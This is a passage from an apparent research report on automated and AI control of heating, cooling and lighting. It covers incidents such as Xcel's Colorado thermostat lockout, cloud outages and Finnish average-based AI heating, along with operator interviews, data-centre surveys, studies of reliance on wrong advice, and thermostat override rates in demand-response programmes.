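Nest announced that it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers. The column applies that figure to all of Nest's customers, while Engadget applies it only to those affected, and the two groups could differ greatly in size. Neither reports how many homes lost heating.

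### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours while outdoor temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C). All had joined AC Rewards, a demand-response programme, in which a utility changes customers' energy use when the grid is strained. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes one man who tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home. The thermostat displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C).

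Customers noticed the lock when they tried to change the temperature. They had been able to override earlier events, but this time they could not. The reports describe no way for customers to regain control before Xcel released the lock.

In its defence, Xcel said that participants had chosen to join and had been paid, with a $100 credit at the start and $25 a year afterwards. Emmett Romine, a vice president of the company, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He acknowledged that the event was briefly uncomfortable, but argued that such programmes help everyone by keeping the system reliable. This argument is serious, because if the grid had run short of power, some customers might have lost their air conditioning altogether, including people who had never joined the programme.

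The defence is weaker on how well customers understood the agreement. Romine confirmed that this was the first time in the programme's six years that people could not override an event. Customers had learned to expect that they could always change the temperature back, and the man in Denver7's report had no idea that the utility could lock him out.

Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C), though nobody seems to have checked the readings. Locking the thermostat at 79°F does not alone explain that figure, because a properly working air conditioner would keep running until the room cooled to that temperature. Those homes may have had air conditioners that were weak or not running, or they may already have been hot when the event began.

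No learned model appears in the accounts of this event. Xcel deliberately let homes get warmer, so the thermostats worked as the utility intended, even though some occupants did not want the change.

A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when a Colorado woman posted a video of a thermostat displaying a warning that she was not allowed to lower the temperature. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reports that AC Rewards had stopped her from setting it below 79°F, although accounts differ about which Xcel programme she had joined. The Daily Dot could not verify the video. Its article, *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026), includes a call for an easier way to opt out for homes with infants or elderly people.

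### Two broken sensors

One August, a professor reported that Room 101 of Olson Hall at the University of California, Davis, was too warm. The occupancy sensor had broken, so the HVAC system received no signal to increase the airflow when the classroom filled with people. According to UC Davis' *How Do Occupancy Sensors Affect Airflow?*, staff remotely changed the setpoint to 74°F (23°C) while a technician repaired the sensor.

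A broken part caused this false vacancy, and the system relied on a simple rule rather than a learned model. The professor could not control the airflow but could report the problem to staff, who could act on the report without visiting the room.

The professor complained only about the temperature, but the broken sensor had also left the classroom short of fresh air. Forty students give off roughly 4 kilowatts of heat, enough to warm a classroom noticeably on a summer day. In cooler weather, that heat might have been welcome, and the shortage of fresh air could have lasted for weeks without a complaint. Changing the setpoint remotely deals with the heat, but it fixes the ventilation only if the extra cooling brings in enough outdoor air for a full room.

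A damaged sensor can also cause the opposite problem. The Fifth Estate, an Australian property news site, quotes the technology consultant Josh Nicholson on an industrial site where a truck hit an air quality sensor on a Friday afternoon. The sensor reported that all the air was bad rather than reporting a fault, and a fan ran at full power all weekend. This case did not involve a learned model either. The account does not mention who discovered the fault or whether anyone could have stopped the fan sooner, but the problem probably lasted so long because it began just before a weekend.

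A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan that normally runs at half speed uses about eight times as much power at full speed. In the 64 hours from 4:00 pm on Friday to 8:00 am on Monday, a fan at full speed would use about as much electricity as it would in three weeks of continuous running at half speed. This wastes electricity, but it is the safer way for an air quality sensor to fail. If the truck had left the sensor reporting clean air, the fan might have slowed down when people needed ventilation.

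### When the cloud goes down

More recent incidents involve the remote servers that many home devices now rely on. On Friday 15 May 2026, Nest users in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to the app that controls their cameras and thermostats. Reports began at about 3:30 am Eastern time, while the company's status page still showed no problems, according to Engadget's *The Nest app is down for many users*. International Business Times' *Google Nest Down?* puts the start later, around mid-morning, and reports that the problems lasted several hours.

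The reports describe a loss of remote control, not a heating failure. People at home could presumably still have used the wall thermostat. The outage was more serious for those who used the app to look after someone else, such as an elderly relative in another town. They could not tell whether that person's home was at a safe temperature, and the status page would have led them to look for the fault in their own router.

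An Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025 caused some mattress covers sold by Eight Sleep to overheat and some of the company's adjustable beds to stick in an inclined position, according to news reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The covers pump heated or cooled water under the sleeper and adjust the water's temperature overnight according to the sleeper's body temperature. They cost more than $2,000 and had no offline mode.

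During an Amazon Web Services outage, Eight Sleep users found their smart beds stuck and overheating. Service returned by 6:00 pm Eastern time, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating*, and customers asked for a way to control the bed without the internet. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* reports that the company then developed a fail-safe. The heater and pump still worked, but users could not turn them down because the bed had lost its connection, regardless of what the product had learned about them. A bed is not a building system, but this design has the same weakness as a heating controller that runs entirely in the cloud.

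### AI heating in Finnish rental homes

Learned models control the heating in many Finnish flats. In October 2018, the landlord Lumo announced that it had tried a system called Leanheat in about 60 buildings and would extend it to another 26,000 homes that autumn. *There's a temperature sensor in my home*, a guide from the landlord SATO, describes a similar system with sensors in about 21,000 homes. The Fast Mode reports that Leanheat's heating service covers 200,000 Finnish apartments.

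Most of these buildings have radiators fed with hot water from a central supply. Sensors in the flats measure temperature and humidity, and the software learns how the building responds to heating and weather. Danfoss, which sells Leanheat, gives the learning period as two weeks in *Artificial intelligence provides comfort for residents in 100,000 apartments* (2018). The software then uses the readings and a weather forecast to set the temperature of the water that flows to all the radiators.

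Landlords claim that this keeps homes at a steadier temperature and saves energy. Pasi Kujansuu, who ran property services for Lumo's owner, hoped staff could fix a cold flat before the tenant complained. The system has helped tenants in at least one case. PSOAS, which rents homes to students, reports that the heating in one of its buildings was turned up because Leanheat found the building too cold.

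#### One average for many flats

LeanHeat cannot heat each flat separately. Juli Living's *Frequently asked questions on LeanHeat* explains that the software calculates the average temperature of the flats in a property and adjusts the heating water to keep that average steady. If sunshine, cooking and people have warmed most of the flats, the radiators can go cold in freezing weather, even in a flat on the shaded corner of the building.

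Suppose the average is 20.5°C and a corner flat is at 18.5°C. Bringing that flat up to 20°C by warming the whole building would raise the average by 1.5°C, to 22°C. M2-Kodit tells tenants in *Heating season 2023* (2023) that one degree changes energy demand by 5%, so the building would use about 7.5% more energy. A landlord who wants to save energy has good reason not to do this. Juli Living acknowledges that the average may have to rise for the coldest flats, but normally keeps to its target out of fairness.

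A tenant in a cold corner flat might buy an electric heater. If the flat has one of the building's ten sensors and the heater warms it by 4°C, the average reading rises by 0.4°C. The software then sends slightly cooler water to every flat, so the neighbours get a little less heat.

Some cold rooms may not affect the average. Lumo planned to put sensors in only some of its flats, and YH Homes says its system measures one spot in each flat and cannot track differences between rooms. A sensor in a warm living room can therefore miss a cold bedroom. In all these cases, the learned model could predict the building's average perfectly and still leave somebody cold, because the landlord chose the average as the target.

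#### Radiators that feel cool

Landlords have had to explain the system to tenants, who are used to judging the heating by touching a radiator. Lumo's *Heating and ventilation* gives similar advice about radiators in general.

| Landlord | Target in living areas | Guidance to tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Lumo | 20–22°C | Radiators may not feel warm in early autumn and late spring, though they are heating the room |
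| SATO | 20–21°C | Some homes may have become cooler after SATO installed sensors, and tenants cannot have a higher temperature |
| Juli Living | 20–21°C | Radiators can be cold in freezing weather if the building's average is high enough |
| M2-Kodit | 20–22°C | Radiators may feel cool for a while even when it is freezing outside |

The advice is physically correct, because water at 30°C still heats a room at 21°C even though the radiator feels cool. But a resting radiator feels the same as one with a stuck valve, so tenants who follow the advice may take longer to report a real fault. A thermometer is a better test. SATO lets tenants check the system by viewing their flat's temperature online for the past week. It also asks them to report a reading that never changes, because the sensor's battery may have died.

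The questions in SATO's guide include why a home became colder after the sensor was installed, which suggests that tenants had noticed. SATO attributes any fall in temperature to closer control, as it began keeping homes at the recommended 20–21°C. Someone whose home used to be 23°C is less comfortable as a result, even though the system is working as the landlord intends.

Flats can also be cold for reasons unrelated to AI. Lumo's *Is it cold in your apartment?* (2025) lists badly set valves, furniture in front of radiators and high humidity, and does not mention automatic control. These causes are common, but tenants who read only this advice would look for the fault in their own flat, even if the water reaching their radiators was too cool.

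#### No public record of cold homes

No press or tenant report in Finnish or English appears to blame AI control for cold homes in Finland. Press coverage has been about savings. Helsingin Sanomat's *Taloyhtiö teki lämpölaskussa mittavat säästöt Espoossa* reports that a 19-flat housing company in Espoo cut its heating use by 18.4% in the first year with a different system, Wattinen. Residents there can tell the system that they are away, and it lowers their setpoint to 17°C. This avoids the usual cause of a false vacancy because the system doesn't have to infer absence from sensor data.

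The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, given how many homes have these systems, but it does not rule out problems. A tenant with a cold flat would normally contact the landlord, and the two might settle the matter privately. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Inadequate condition of a rental apartment* tells tenants they have a right to a reasonable rent reduction if defects affect living in the flat. Such cases could go to a court or a disputes board without appearing in a newspaper, and the tenant might not know that software had set the water temperature.

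HeadTopics' *AI-styrning sänker värmekostnaderna för bostadsrättsförening i Umeå* describes a Swedish housing association with 36 flats that cut its energy use by 24% in a year, partly by correcting excessive ventilation. A few residents still complain of cold, and the board now answers them with sensor data showing that the temperature is correct. The data can show whether the air is at 21°C, but not whether a resident sitting in a draught is comfortable. If the board relies only on the readings, it may overlook the draught.

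*Huoneiston lämmöstä tehtiin lisäpalvelu* (Yli-Korhonen, 2026) describes a trial in nine rental buildings in Kotka, Finland, where the landlord lets tenants accept 20°C in return for a rebate or pay extra for 23°C. The supplier argues that without this choice, a tenant who is cold at 21°C may use an electric heater, which is a fire risk. The arrangement allows for differences between people, but a pensioner who needs 23°C may be less able to pay for it than a healthy neighbour who would be content at 20°C.

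### Who is most at risk

The World Health Organization advises keeping homes at 18°C or above in cold seasons, and warmer for vulnerable people. Lumo applies Finnish limits under which a living room must not stay below 18°C for long or rise above 32°C outside the heating season. These are health limits rather than comfort targets, and the Finnish landlords aim for 20°C or higher.

Cold narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure, which strains the heart. It can also worsen asthma and other lung diseases. Heat makes the heart work harder to cool the body and can cause dehydration. Older people, babies and people with heart or lung disease are most at risk from both. Some medicines make heat more dangerous by reducing sweating or increasing fluid loss.

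A single temperature limit suits some people better than others. In 2025, Lumo advised that about 18°C is the best bedroom temperature for sleep, which may be comfortable for a healthy adult under a duvet. The baby's room in the Nest incident was at almost the same temperature, but a baby cannot fetch another blanket. If the baby had stayed asleep, the room would have kept cooling until somebody woke up.

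The Colorado homes that reportedly reached 88°F were about one degree Celsius below the Finnish upper limit. A few hours at that temperature would be unpleasant for most adults but could be dangerous for a frail person who lives alone and is not drinking enough. The length of exposure also matters. The Colorado lock ended the same day, while a flat that is too cold because of a building-wide average may stay too cold all winter.

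The people most at risk are often the least able to correct the system. An older person may not feel a gradual change in temperature, and someone with dementia may not understand a message on a thermostat. A person who cannot leave bed cannot reach a switch in the hall. They need a temperature limit that protects them without their help, or someone who checks on them.

### Failures that nobody counts

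Case reports can't show how often these systems fail, and they overrepresent failures that people notice and publicise. A school with 7,000 lights on all night is visible from the road, and it became a joke on Saturday Night Live. The broken sensor in Olson Hall is known because a professor complained and the university wrote about it. A bedroom that went without fresh air for a night would not have been recorded.

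Simultaneous failures also attract more attention than scattered ones. When 22,000 thermostats lock during the same afternoon, reporters call the utility. If the same number of ordinary thermostats failed on different days of the year, only the affected households and their repair firms would know. News coverage can therefore make connected systems seem less reliable than the devices they replaced, even if the connected systems fail less often. People may also overestimate the reliability of learned controllers, because a fault can look like an ordinary cold room.

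New York's records of ordinary heating show how much complaints can differ from failures. In the winter of 2025–26, New Yorkers filed about 305,000 no-heat complaints, a record, according to SparkyData's *Not just the cold* (2026). Had they complained at the same rate per unit of cold as in the 16 winters to 2019, they would have filed about 206,000. City inspectors also found more than twice as many heating violations as before the pandemic, so the rise is probably not just because people were readier to complain. The records do not show whether old boilers, landlords' finances or something else caused the rise.

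The complaints also leave out almost all public housing, where nearly two in five households had a heating breakdown of six hours or more in the winter of 2021–22. Judging the city's heating by complaints alone would therefore have missed some of its coldest homes.

Blaming or praising AI requires a comparison with ordinary heating. In New York's housing survey, about one renter household in eight had a heating breakdown of at least six hours in 2017. At that rate, about 3,250 of 26,000 homes would have such a breakdown in a winter without any AI. Finnish buildings are probably more reliable, so this is only an illustration, but a few cold flats among Lumo's homes would not prove that Leanheat was at fault.

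The Finnish landlords already have much of the data needed to calculate how often flats are too cold. Their sensors record the temperature of many individual flats, so a landlord could publish the share of winter hours when those flats were below 18°C and below 20°C. Comparing AI-controlled buildings with similar ones that have sensors but conventional heating control would show whether more residents are cold under AI control.

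## Interviews and surveys of building operators

News reports about a failed thermostat or lighting system rarely explain why operators did not step in sooner. Some operators may trust their systems too much or switch off good ones out of distrust, but interviews more often describe operators who could not easily tell whether the system was right. Most of these interviews concern ordinary building automation, so they reveal more about the conditions in which operators would supervise AI than about how they treat it.

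### What operators hear from occupants

*Communication Breakdown*, by Ruiz, Day and colleagues, analyses 72 interviews with operators and facility managers in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Italy, Germany, Poland and Singapore. An international team held the interviews remotely between January and November 2020, asking 23 questions about training, building systems and contact with occupants. The buildings included offices, hospitals, hotels and blocks of flats, and had between 100 and 15,000 occupants. The team chose participants with varied jobs and experience instead of drawing a random sample, so the results show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

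Many operators learned of a problem only when occupants were very uncomfortable. Complaints often passed through several people before reaching someone who could change the system, and occupants often ignored surveys. Operators who served fewer occupants seemed to know their occupants' needs better. Some operators regarded discomfort as a personal preference, and others said their job was only to cut energy use while meeting legal or contractual minimums. Operators with either view are unlikely to treat a complaint as evidence that the controls are wrong.

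Some operators had taken control away from occupants after people blocked vents or chose extreme setpoints. This protected the equipment, but the operators probably also lost information, since people repeatedly turning up a thermostat is a sign that the room is cold.

André, Bandurski and colleagues compared the same 72 interviews by country. Climate strongly influenced what occupants complained about but had little effect on how operators ran their buildings. Operators also lacked clear guidelines and standards for adapting a building to its occupants, so they would have no agreed benchmark for judging an AI system's settings.

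*The Information Gap in Occupant-Centric Building Operations* (Hahn, Heiler and colleagues, 2022) describes ten interviews in southern Germany in more detail. These came from the same international project, so they are not independent confirmation. The operators named occupants' feedback among their most helpful sources of information twice as often as data from the building's management system. Few had central records of which rooms people were using. Most systems recorded indoor air temperature, but operators hardly used it, and only one building ran mainly on live sensor data.

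Most of the ten operators nevertheless rated their occupants as comfortable or very comfortable, and their own understanding of occupants' needs as good or very good. The researchers did not interview the occupants, so it is unclear whether these ratings were accurate. One operator said that knowing everyone's preferred temperature would not help him, because he could centrally adjust only the temperature of the water supplied to the heating system.

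An AI system that estimated occupancy would give most of these operators information they now lack, so they would have little to check its estimates against.

### When everything on the screen is green

For *Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings* (2014), Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues interviewed 10 building operators and 12 other building staff in California and studied four buildings in detail. Most of the operators worked in buildings with high energy ratings, so conditions in typical buildings may be worse.

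In one local government building, the operator checked the building management system whenever someone complained about the temperature. "If we see everything is green, then it's okay," he said. But the display could not show whether the system's limits suited the occupants. Researchers interviewed 22 of them, and only 32% were satisfied with the temperature, compared with 47% across 101 Californian buildings. The most common complaint was being too cold. The 22 were volunteers, so the 32% is only a rough guide.

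The operator of another building took the opposite view, that discomfort was real even when the thermostat read 72°F (22°C). His building had more than 100 rooftop units, so he could adjust small areas separately. Yet only 43% of respondents from his largest tenant were satisfied with the temperature.

Some buildings had informal rules for when to act on complaints, such as waiting until at least five people had complained. If a wrong setback leaves 20 people cold and each has a one-in-ten chance of complaining, the chance of five or more complaints is about 4%. A person the sensors miss in a private office could never reach the threshold alone.

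One facilities manager argued that if a change affects 3,000 people and five complain, those five should not decide the matter. This is a reasonable defence of such rules for a change in the general temperature, which all 3,000 people experience. It does not apply when the system wrongly treats an occupied space as vacant, because that error may affect only the person who complained.

Operators can also defer to instructions that have nothing to do with software. A building scientist told the researchers that operators of a large office building followed a California governor's order on temperature setpoints. The building's interior needed cooling about 360 days a year, and the order increased energy use by making operators cool it further. This is one person's account, but it shows that people may carry out a bad instruction because of who issued it.

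### Too few people and unfamiliar skills

The operator with the green display was one of three people who looked after several dozen buildings. If there were 36 buildings and each person worked 40 hours a week, the crew would have three hours and 20 minutes a week for each building, including repairs and travel. He had received little training on the management system and wanted more, but he had little time to learn and relied on vendors.

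Many operators also lacked the records they would need to tell whether an AI system was saving energy and whether the savings were worth the complaints. Moezzi and colleagues cite a survey of New York City operators training for certification, in which fewer than half saw energy bills regularly and very few downloaded past data on major equipment.

Digital controls can also be harder to inspect than the equipment they replace. Dimitrov (2024), in *The New Work of Building Operations in the Digital Age*, interviewed facilities staff at the University of Washington, which was replacing many of its pneumatic (compressed-air) controls. One interviewee said that a patient technician could work out what an old control did by tracing its connections, but could not learn a digital controller's program by looking at the device. Another said that qualified people were hard to find and that new staff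 needed years of training. A third said that ten years earlier one technician could fix a fault in an irrigation system, but that this now took three or four people.

The university also had a "smart" greenhouse from a small European vendor. Staff struggled to get support, and after the vendor went out of business they returned to more traditional methods. They could do this because they still had a workable alternative, unlike the Massachusetts school whose lights stayed on for 18 months.

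These accounts are better evidence that staff lack new skills than that they have lost old ones. Automation may well erode an operator's ability to run a building by hand, since people in many jobs forget skills they stop practising. To measure this, researchers would have to test the same operators before and after automation, or compare operators who differ only in how much they rely on it.

### What data-centre operators would let AI do

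Each year, the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, asks them which decisions they would let an AI system make if it were adequately trained on past data. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) reports the answers of 630 respondents in 2025, and *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports those of another 613 in 2026.

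| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data or alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The changes in the two equipment rows are small enough to be due to chance. In both years, about one in three respondents would let AI control equipment, and about one in seven would let it change configurations. Smolaks knew of no product in 2025 that could configure mechanical and electrical equipment fully automatically, so none of the respondents could have used what they were judging. The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that some opinions reflect reports about consumer chatbots more than experience with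 specialist tools.

Operators' common objections include losing control, not being able to see how the system reached a decision, not knowing who is accountable, and staff failing to learn skills. Smolaks expects operators to prefer systems that give advice. These save less energy than full automation but let operators build confidence first.

Operators who are reluctant to hand over control can still rely too much on AI. Most respondents would let AI analyse alarms, and a system that ranks alarms influences which problems an operator sees first. If it wrongly ranks a serious fault last, the operator may never get to it, even though the AI doesn't control any equipment. About nine in ten respondents to the 2026 survey were also very or mostly confident in their operational data. Donnellan and colleagues warn that this confidence is useful only if somebody checks and maintains the data.

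These answers are an imperfect guide to offices because failure costs much more in a data centre. Of 77 data-centre respondents who had had a significant outage in the previous three years, 71% put the cost of their worst one at $100,000 or more. An office manager risks complaints and a higher energy bill, so might accept AI control more readily.

Data centres also have a simpler emergency response. Vigilent, whose software has controlled data-centre cooling since 2008, says its system switches to full cooling if the AI has a problem. Servers tolerate that well, but people in an office would soon be cold. It is also harder for an operator to judge comfort in an office than to check the temperature of the air entering servers, because people differ, move around and often do not complain.

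### How a display can hide a fault

Even an operator with time, training and good sensors can miss a fault if the screen presents the information badly. Clark and Renz's 2026 conference paper from a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, *A Situation Awareness Framework for Designing Effective Interfaces for Smart Buildings*, applies the idea of situation awareness from aviation. The term means noticing the important facts, understanding what they mean together and anticipating what will happen next.

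Clark and Renz compare three generations of screens for air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and move air. Each generation displayed roughly two to three times as much data as the one before, although the equipment had hardly changed. The extra numbers and graphics made the important readings harder to find.

Their first worked example is a chilled-water plant, which sends cold water to coils that cool the building's air. Here is an invented fault in such a plant. On a hot day, water normally leaves the chiller at 7°C and returns at 13°C, at a flow of 50 litres per second. Since a litre of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per degree, the cooling delivered is

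$$4.2 \times 50 \times (13 - 7) = 1{,}260\ \text{kW}.$$

Then a valve sticks, and half the water flows back to the chiller without passing through the coils. The mixed return water is now at 10°C, so the plant delivers only 630 kW.

The operator's screen shows the chiller and pumps running and water leaving at exactly its 7°C setpoint, all marked green. The sign of trouble is the 10°C return temperature, one number among dozens. Even an operator who notices it may not find it strange, because 10°C would be normal on a mild day, when the building needs less cooling.

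To understand the fault, the operator has to combine that number with others that may be on different screens. The weather is hot, the pumps are at full flow and the rooms are getting warmer, so the cold water must be coming back without absorbing much heat. The operator can then predict whether the plant will keep up in the afternoon. If the building will need 1,000 kW by 3:00 pm and the plant can deliver only 630 kW, the rooms will keep warming.

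An operator who misses a stuck valve will probably learn of the problem from complaints, and may respond by lowering the chilled-water setpoint. That would cool the rooms a little, but it would also use more electricity and leave the valve stuck.

In Clark and Renz's design, the first screen shows the plant's load and efficiency beside their targets, so a load of 630 kW on a hot afternoon would stand out. The operator could then open a screen for one chiller that lists faults, such as too small a difference between the water temperatures. The design seems sensible, but they have not yet tested whether it helps operators find faults faster.

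The display matters more with a predictive or learning controller because unusual operation may be planned. If the chiller starts at 5:00 am, the controller may be cooling the building before electricity prices rise, or a sensor may have failed. An operator who cannot see the reason might leave a fault running or cancel a good plan. Clark and Renz recommend showing the active mode, any overrides and the reasons for a changed setpoint. They also argue that operators can trust faulty readings too much and distrust questionable ones when a display does not show how reliable its data are.

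### Experiments on wrong advice

Interviews cannot measure how often operators accept wrong advice, because the operator and the interviewer may not know which advice was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can control which advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

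Researchers in these experiments often tried to improve people's judgment, for example by explaining the AI's answer. Seven studies reported that such measures helped, five reported harm, and six found no clear effect. As in the maze experiments described earlier, explanations may help only when they make the AI's answer much easier to check. An explanation on a building dashboard might therefore do little if the operator still has to visit the room.

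Raees and Papangelis also warn against treating agreement with an AI as good judgment. Suppose a program recommends 20 settings a day and 19 are right. An operator who accepts them all will be right 95% of the time but will accept every wrong one.

Checking can still make matters worse. Suppose a second operator catches half of the wrong settings but also rejects 5% of the good ones. On average, this operator accepts half a wrong setting a day and rejects 0.95 good ones, a total of 1.45 mistakes instead of one. In general, checking pays only if

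$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,r\,L,$$

where e is the share of settings that are wrong, c the share of those that the operator catches and r the share of good settings that the operator rejects. H is the harm from a wrong setting and L the loss from rejecting a good one. With these numbers, H has to be at least 1.9 times L, before counting the operator's time. A missed patient in a cold room would easily justify the checking, but an unnecessary hour of lighting in an empty corridor might not.

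The experiments are only loosely comparable with building operation. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, and the most common settings were education, work and leisure. Twenty used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In a building, the controller usually acts first, and the operator may look at the result hours later or not at all.

Experience could push the results in either direction. A veteran engineer might recognise an absurd valve position that a novice would accept, but may also have stopped checking valve positions if the system has been right for five years.

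### How one building can have both problems

The interviews give some indirect support to the idea that understaffing, unfamiliar software and trust in dashboards cause overreliance on AI. The support is indirect because the operator who trusted the green display was relying on ordinary automation, not AI.

One of the German operators remembered trying presence-controlled lighting and turning it off after too many complaints. The decision was understandable, since motion sensors can miss people working at their desks, although a longer time-out might have kept some of the savings. Hahn and colleagues also report that the only occupancy detection meant for running a building had been deactivated because of complaints or poor maintenance.

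Zech and colleagues describe operators who disable AI systems because they distrust them. They add that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and may have to explain a failure to tenants or regulators. Relying on decisions they cannot explain is therefore a personal risk for managers, even if those decisions are usually right. The researchers base this account on their own projects and did not count how many operators disabled a system.

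Simple automation can go unused as well. Moezzi and colleagues cite a 2009 inspection in which 35 of 55 US Department of Energy facilities were not using setbacks outside working hours, although 20 of the 35 had them in place or available. The figures do not show how many operators had rejected the setbacks and how many had never set them up.

Operators can rely too much on some automated controls while rejecting others, because they respond to the errors they notice. People notice when the lights go out but rarely notice stale air. An operator who goes by complaints could therefore disable the lighting control over annoying mistakes and keep the ventilation control, even though its mistakes may affect people's health.

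Lack of time pushes operators either to ignore complaints or to switch the controller off. Finding out why a room is cold may take an afternoon, while switching the controller off takes a minute. Which they do may depend more on how many people are complaining than on whether the controller is right.

In a hypothetical office with a new learning controller, the dashboard shows no problems during a mild autumn, and the operator accepts the controller's settings without checking them. In January, a faulty sensor makes the controller treat one busy floor as empty, and 30 people complain in a morning. The operator switches the controller off throughout the building, including on nine floors where it was working well. A technician replaces the sensor a week later, but the operator no longer trusts the controller and leaves it off. The following year, a new operator finds the building running on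 a fixed schedule and assumes there is a good reason for it.

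## Evidence on manual override and fallback controls

The bluntest form of manual override is switching off the whole controller, as when an operator shuts one down on ten floors because of one bad sensor. Narrower tools can correct an error without shutting down the whole system. An occupant can temporarily change one room's temperature, and an operator can take over a single valve or schedule. Fixed limits can block extreme commands, and simpler local control can take over when the main program fails.

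### Four tools and their blind spots

| Tool | What triggers it | What it can correct | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant's temporary change | Someone in the room acts | A temperature or light level that the person notices | Stale air, and discomfort of people who are asleep or cannot reach the control |
| Operator's override | Building staff act | A wrong schedule, a faulty sensor or a bad plan for many rooms | Faults that the screen hides, and rooms nobody complains about |
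| Fixed limits | Any command outside a set range | Extreme commands, whatever caused them | Wrong commands inside the range |
| Fallback to local control | Data or communications fail a check | Lost, old or implausible data | Wrong data that look normal |

Neither of the tools that rely on people does much about stale air, but a fixed minimum for outdoor air can help because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If the controller in the one-person office described earlier can never cut outdoor air below half its normal flow, carbon dioxide levels off at 1,000 parts per million above the outdoor level, even if the sensors never detect the person. With no outdoor air, it would keep rising. The minimum also means the owner pays to ventilate the office at half flow when it is empty.

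A temperature limit is only as accurate as its sensor. If the sensor reads 3°C too high, a controller with an 18°C minimum can let the room fall to 15°C.

Where the limit is placed also matters. In the Yokohama trial it was part of GPT-4's prompt, which a language model could fail to follow, whereas a limit in the local controller holds whatever the model produces. Neubauer and colleagues recommend checks between a language model and the equipment it can affect. Zech and colleagues want software to check every AI command against physical and safety limits before the building carries it out.

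### How often people override

Demand-response programmes provide the best measurements of overriding, because a utility changes thousands of thermostats at a known time and the thermostats record who changes them back. Ontario's Peak Perks programme cools homes in advance on hot afternoons, then raises their setpoints for three hours. Each event in 2024 included about 139,000 thermostats on average. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) gives override rates of 14% to 33% per event, with higher rates on hotter days.

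A smaller study found a similar rate. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* examined 403 thermostats in Southern California Edison's 2019 programme. Roughly 15% of participants overrode each event, however long it lasted.

People who object may do so early, which would explain why the length of an event made little difference. In *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, which covers 1,400 single-occupant homes, the median response came 15 minutes after a setpoint change of 8°F (4.4°C) and 30 minutes after a change of 2°F (1.1°C). But Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, report that savings in Sacramento fade over the hours of an event, partly because some customers get too hot and reset their thermostats.

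*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* analysed about 5,000 US households. The important factors in whether a household overrode were indoor and outdoor temperature, the type of housing, whether it had overridden before and how many demand flexibility events it had already been through.

In the Southern California study, overrides reduced the programme's estimated contribution to grid reliability from 34% to 25%. Such losses give utilities a reason to lock thermostats, as Xcel did in Colorado. But overrides are most valuable to occupants on the hottest days, when a higher indoor temperature is most dangerous.

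Some thermostats never carry out the utility's command. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues examined rejected control signals and opt-outs in two Californian projects. If a thermostat rejects a signal or is offline, the home stays at its usual temperature even though nobody opted out. A utility that counted these homes as overrides would overestimate how many people objected.

Participants may not know whether they have overridden an event. Huston and colleagues surveyed 156 people with Nest or ecobee thermostats. Among ecobee owners, 38% said they had adjusted the thermostat to stay comfortable during events, but only 18% said they had opted out. The programme counts an adjustment during an event as an opt-out, so some of these owners had probably opted out without realising. The programme's operator and its contractor also define opt-outs differently.

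### Why few overrides can hide discomfort

Many people who stay in an event find other ways to cope with the heat. In the Ontario survey, 44% of ecobee owners and 30% of Nest owners used fans, and 37% of Nest owners closed their blinds. A controller that learned only from thermostat changes would count them as comfortable if they left the thermostat alone. However, most respondents reported little or no effect on their comfort, so many of those who made no change probably were comfortable.

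Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for treating a lack of manual overrides as consent in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*. In a randomised experiment with 2,133 ecobee thermostats in Ontario, the company encouraged some owners to turn on a feature that reduces air conditioning when electricity is expensive. In homes that used the feature because of this encouragement, it raised the setpoint by an average of 1.68°F (0.9°C) in the most expensive hours and cut the air conditioner's running time by 88%.

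Owners seldom overrode the feature, and Blonz and colleagues found little sign that owners turned it off or left home to escape the heat. The researchers conclude that people were willing to accept a little discomfort to save money. They argue that the effort of overriding was not prohibitive, since some owners did it occasionally.

The argument is persuasive for these owners, who had bought the thermostat, agreed to use the feature and could choose how strongly it acted, but it is weaker for an office worker who did none of those things. The savings were also only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, so some owners may not have thought about the trade-off.

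The feature raised average discomfort by only about 0.2°F (0.1°C), but nearly all of the increase was in the third of homes that were usually occupied during the day. If all of it was in those homes, their average increase was about 0.6°F (0.3°C).

Even that may be too low, because Blonz and colleagues counted people as uncomfortable only when the temperature differed from their preference and a motion sensor detected somebody. Someone napping in a hot room would have added nothing to the total. The study therefore misses discomfort among people who keep still, just as some occupancy systems miss the people themselves.

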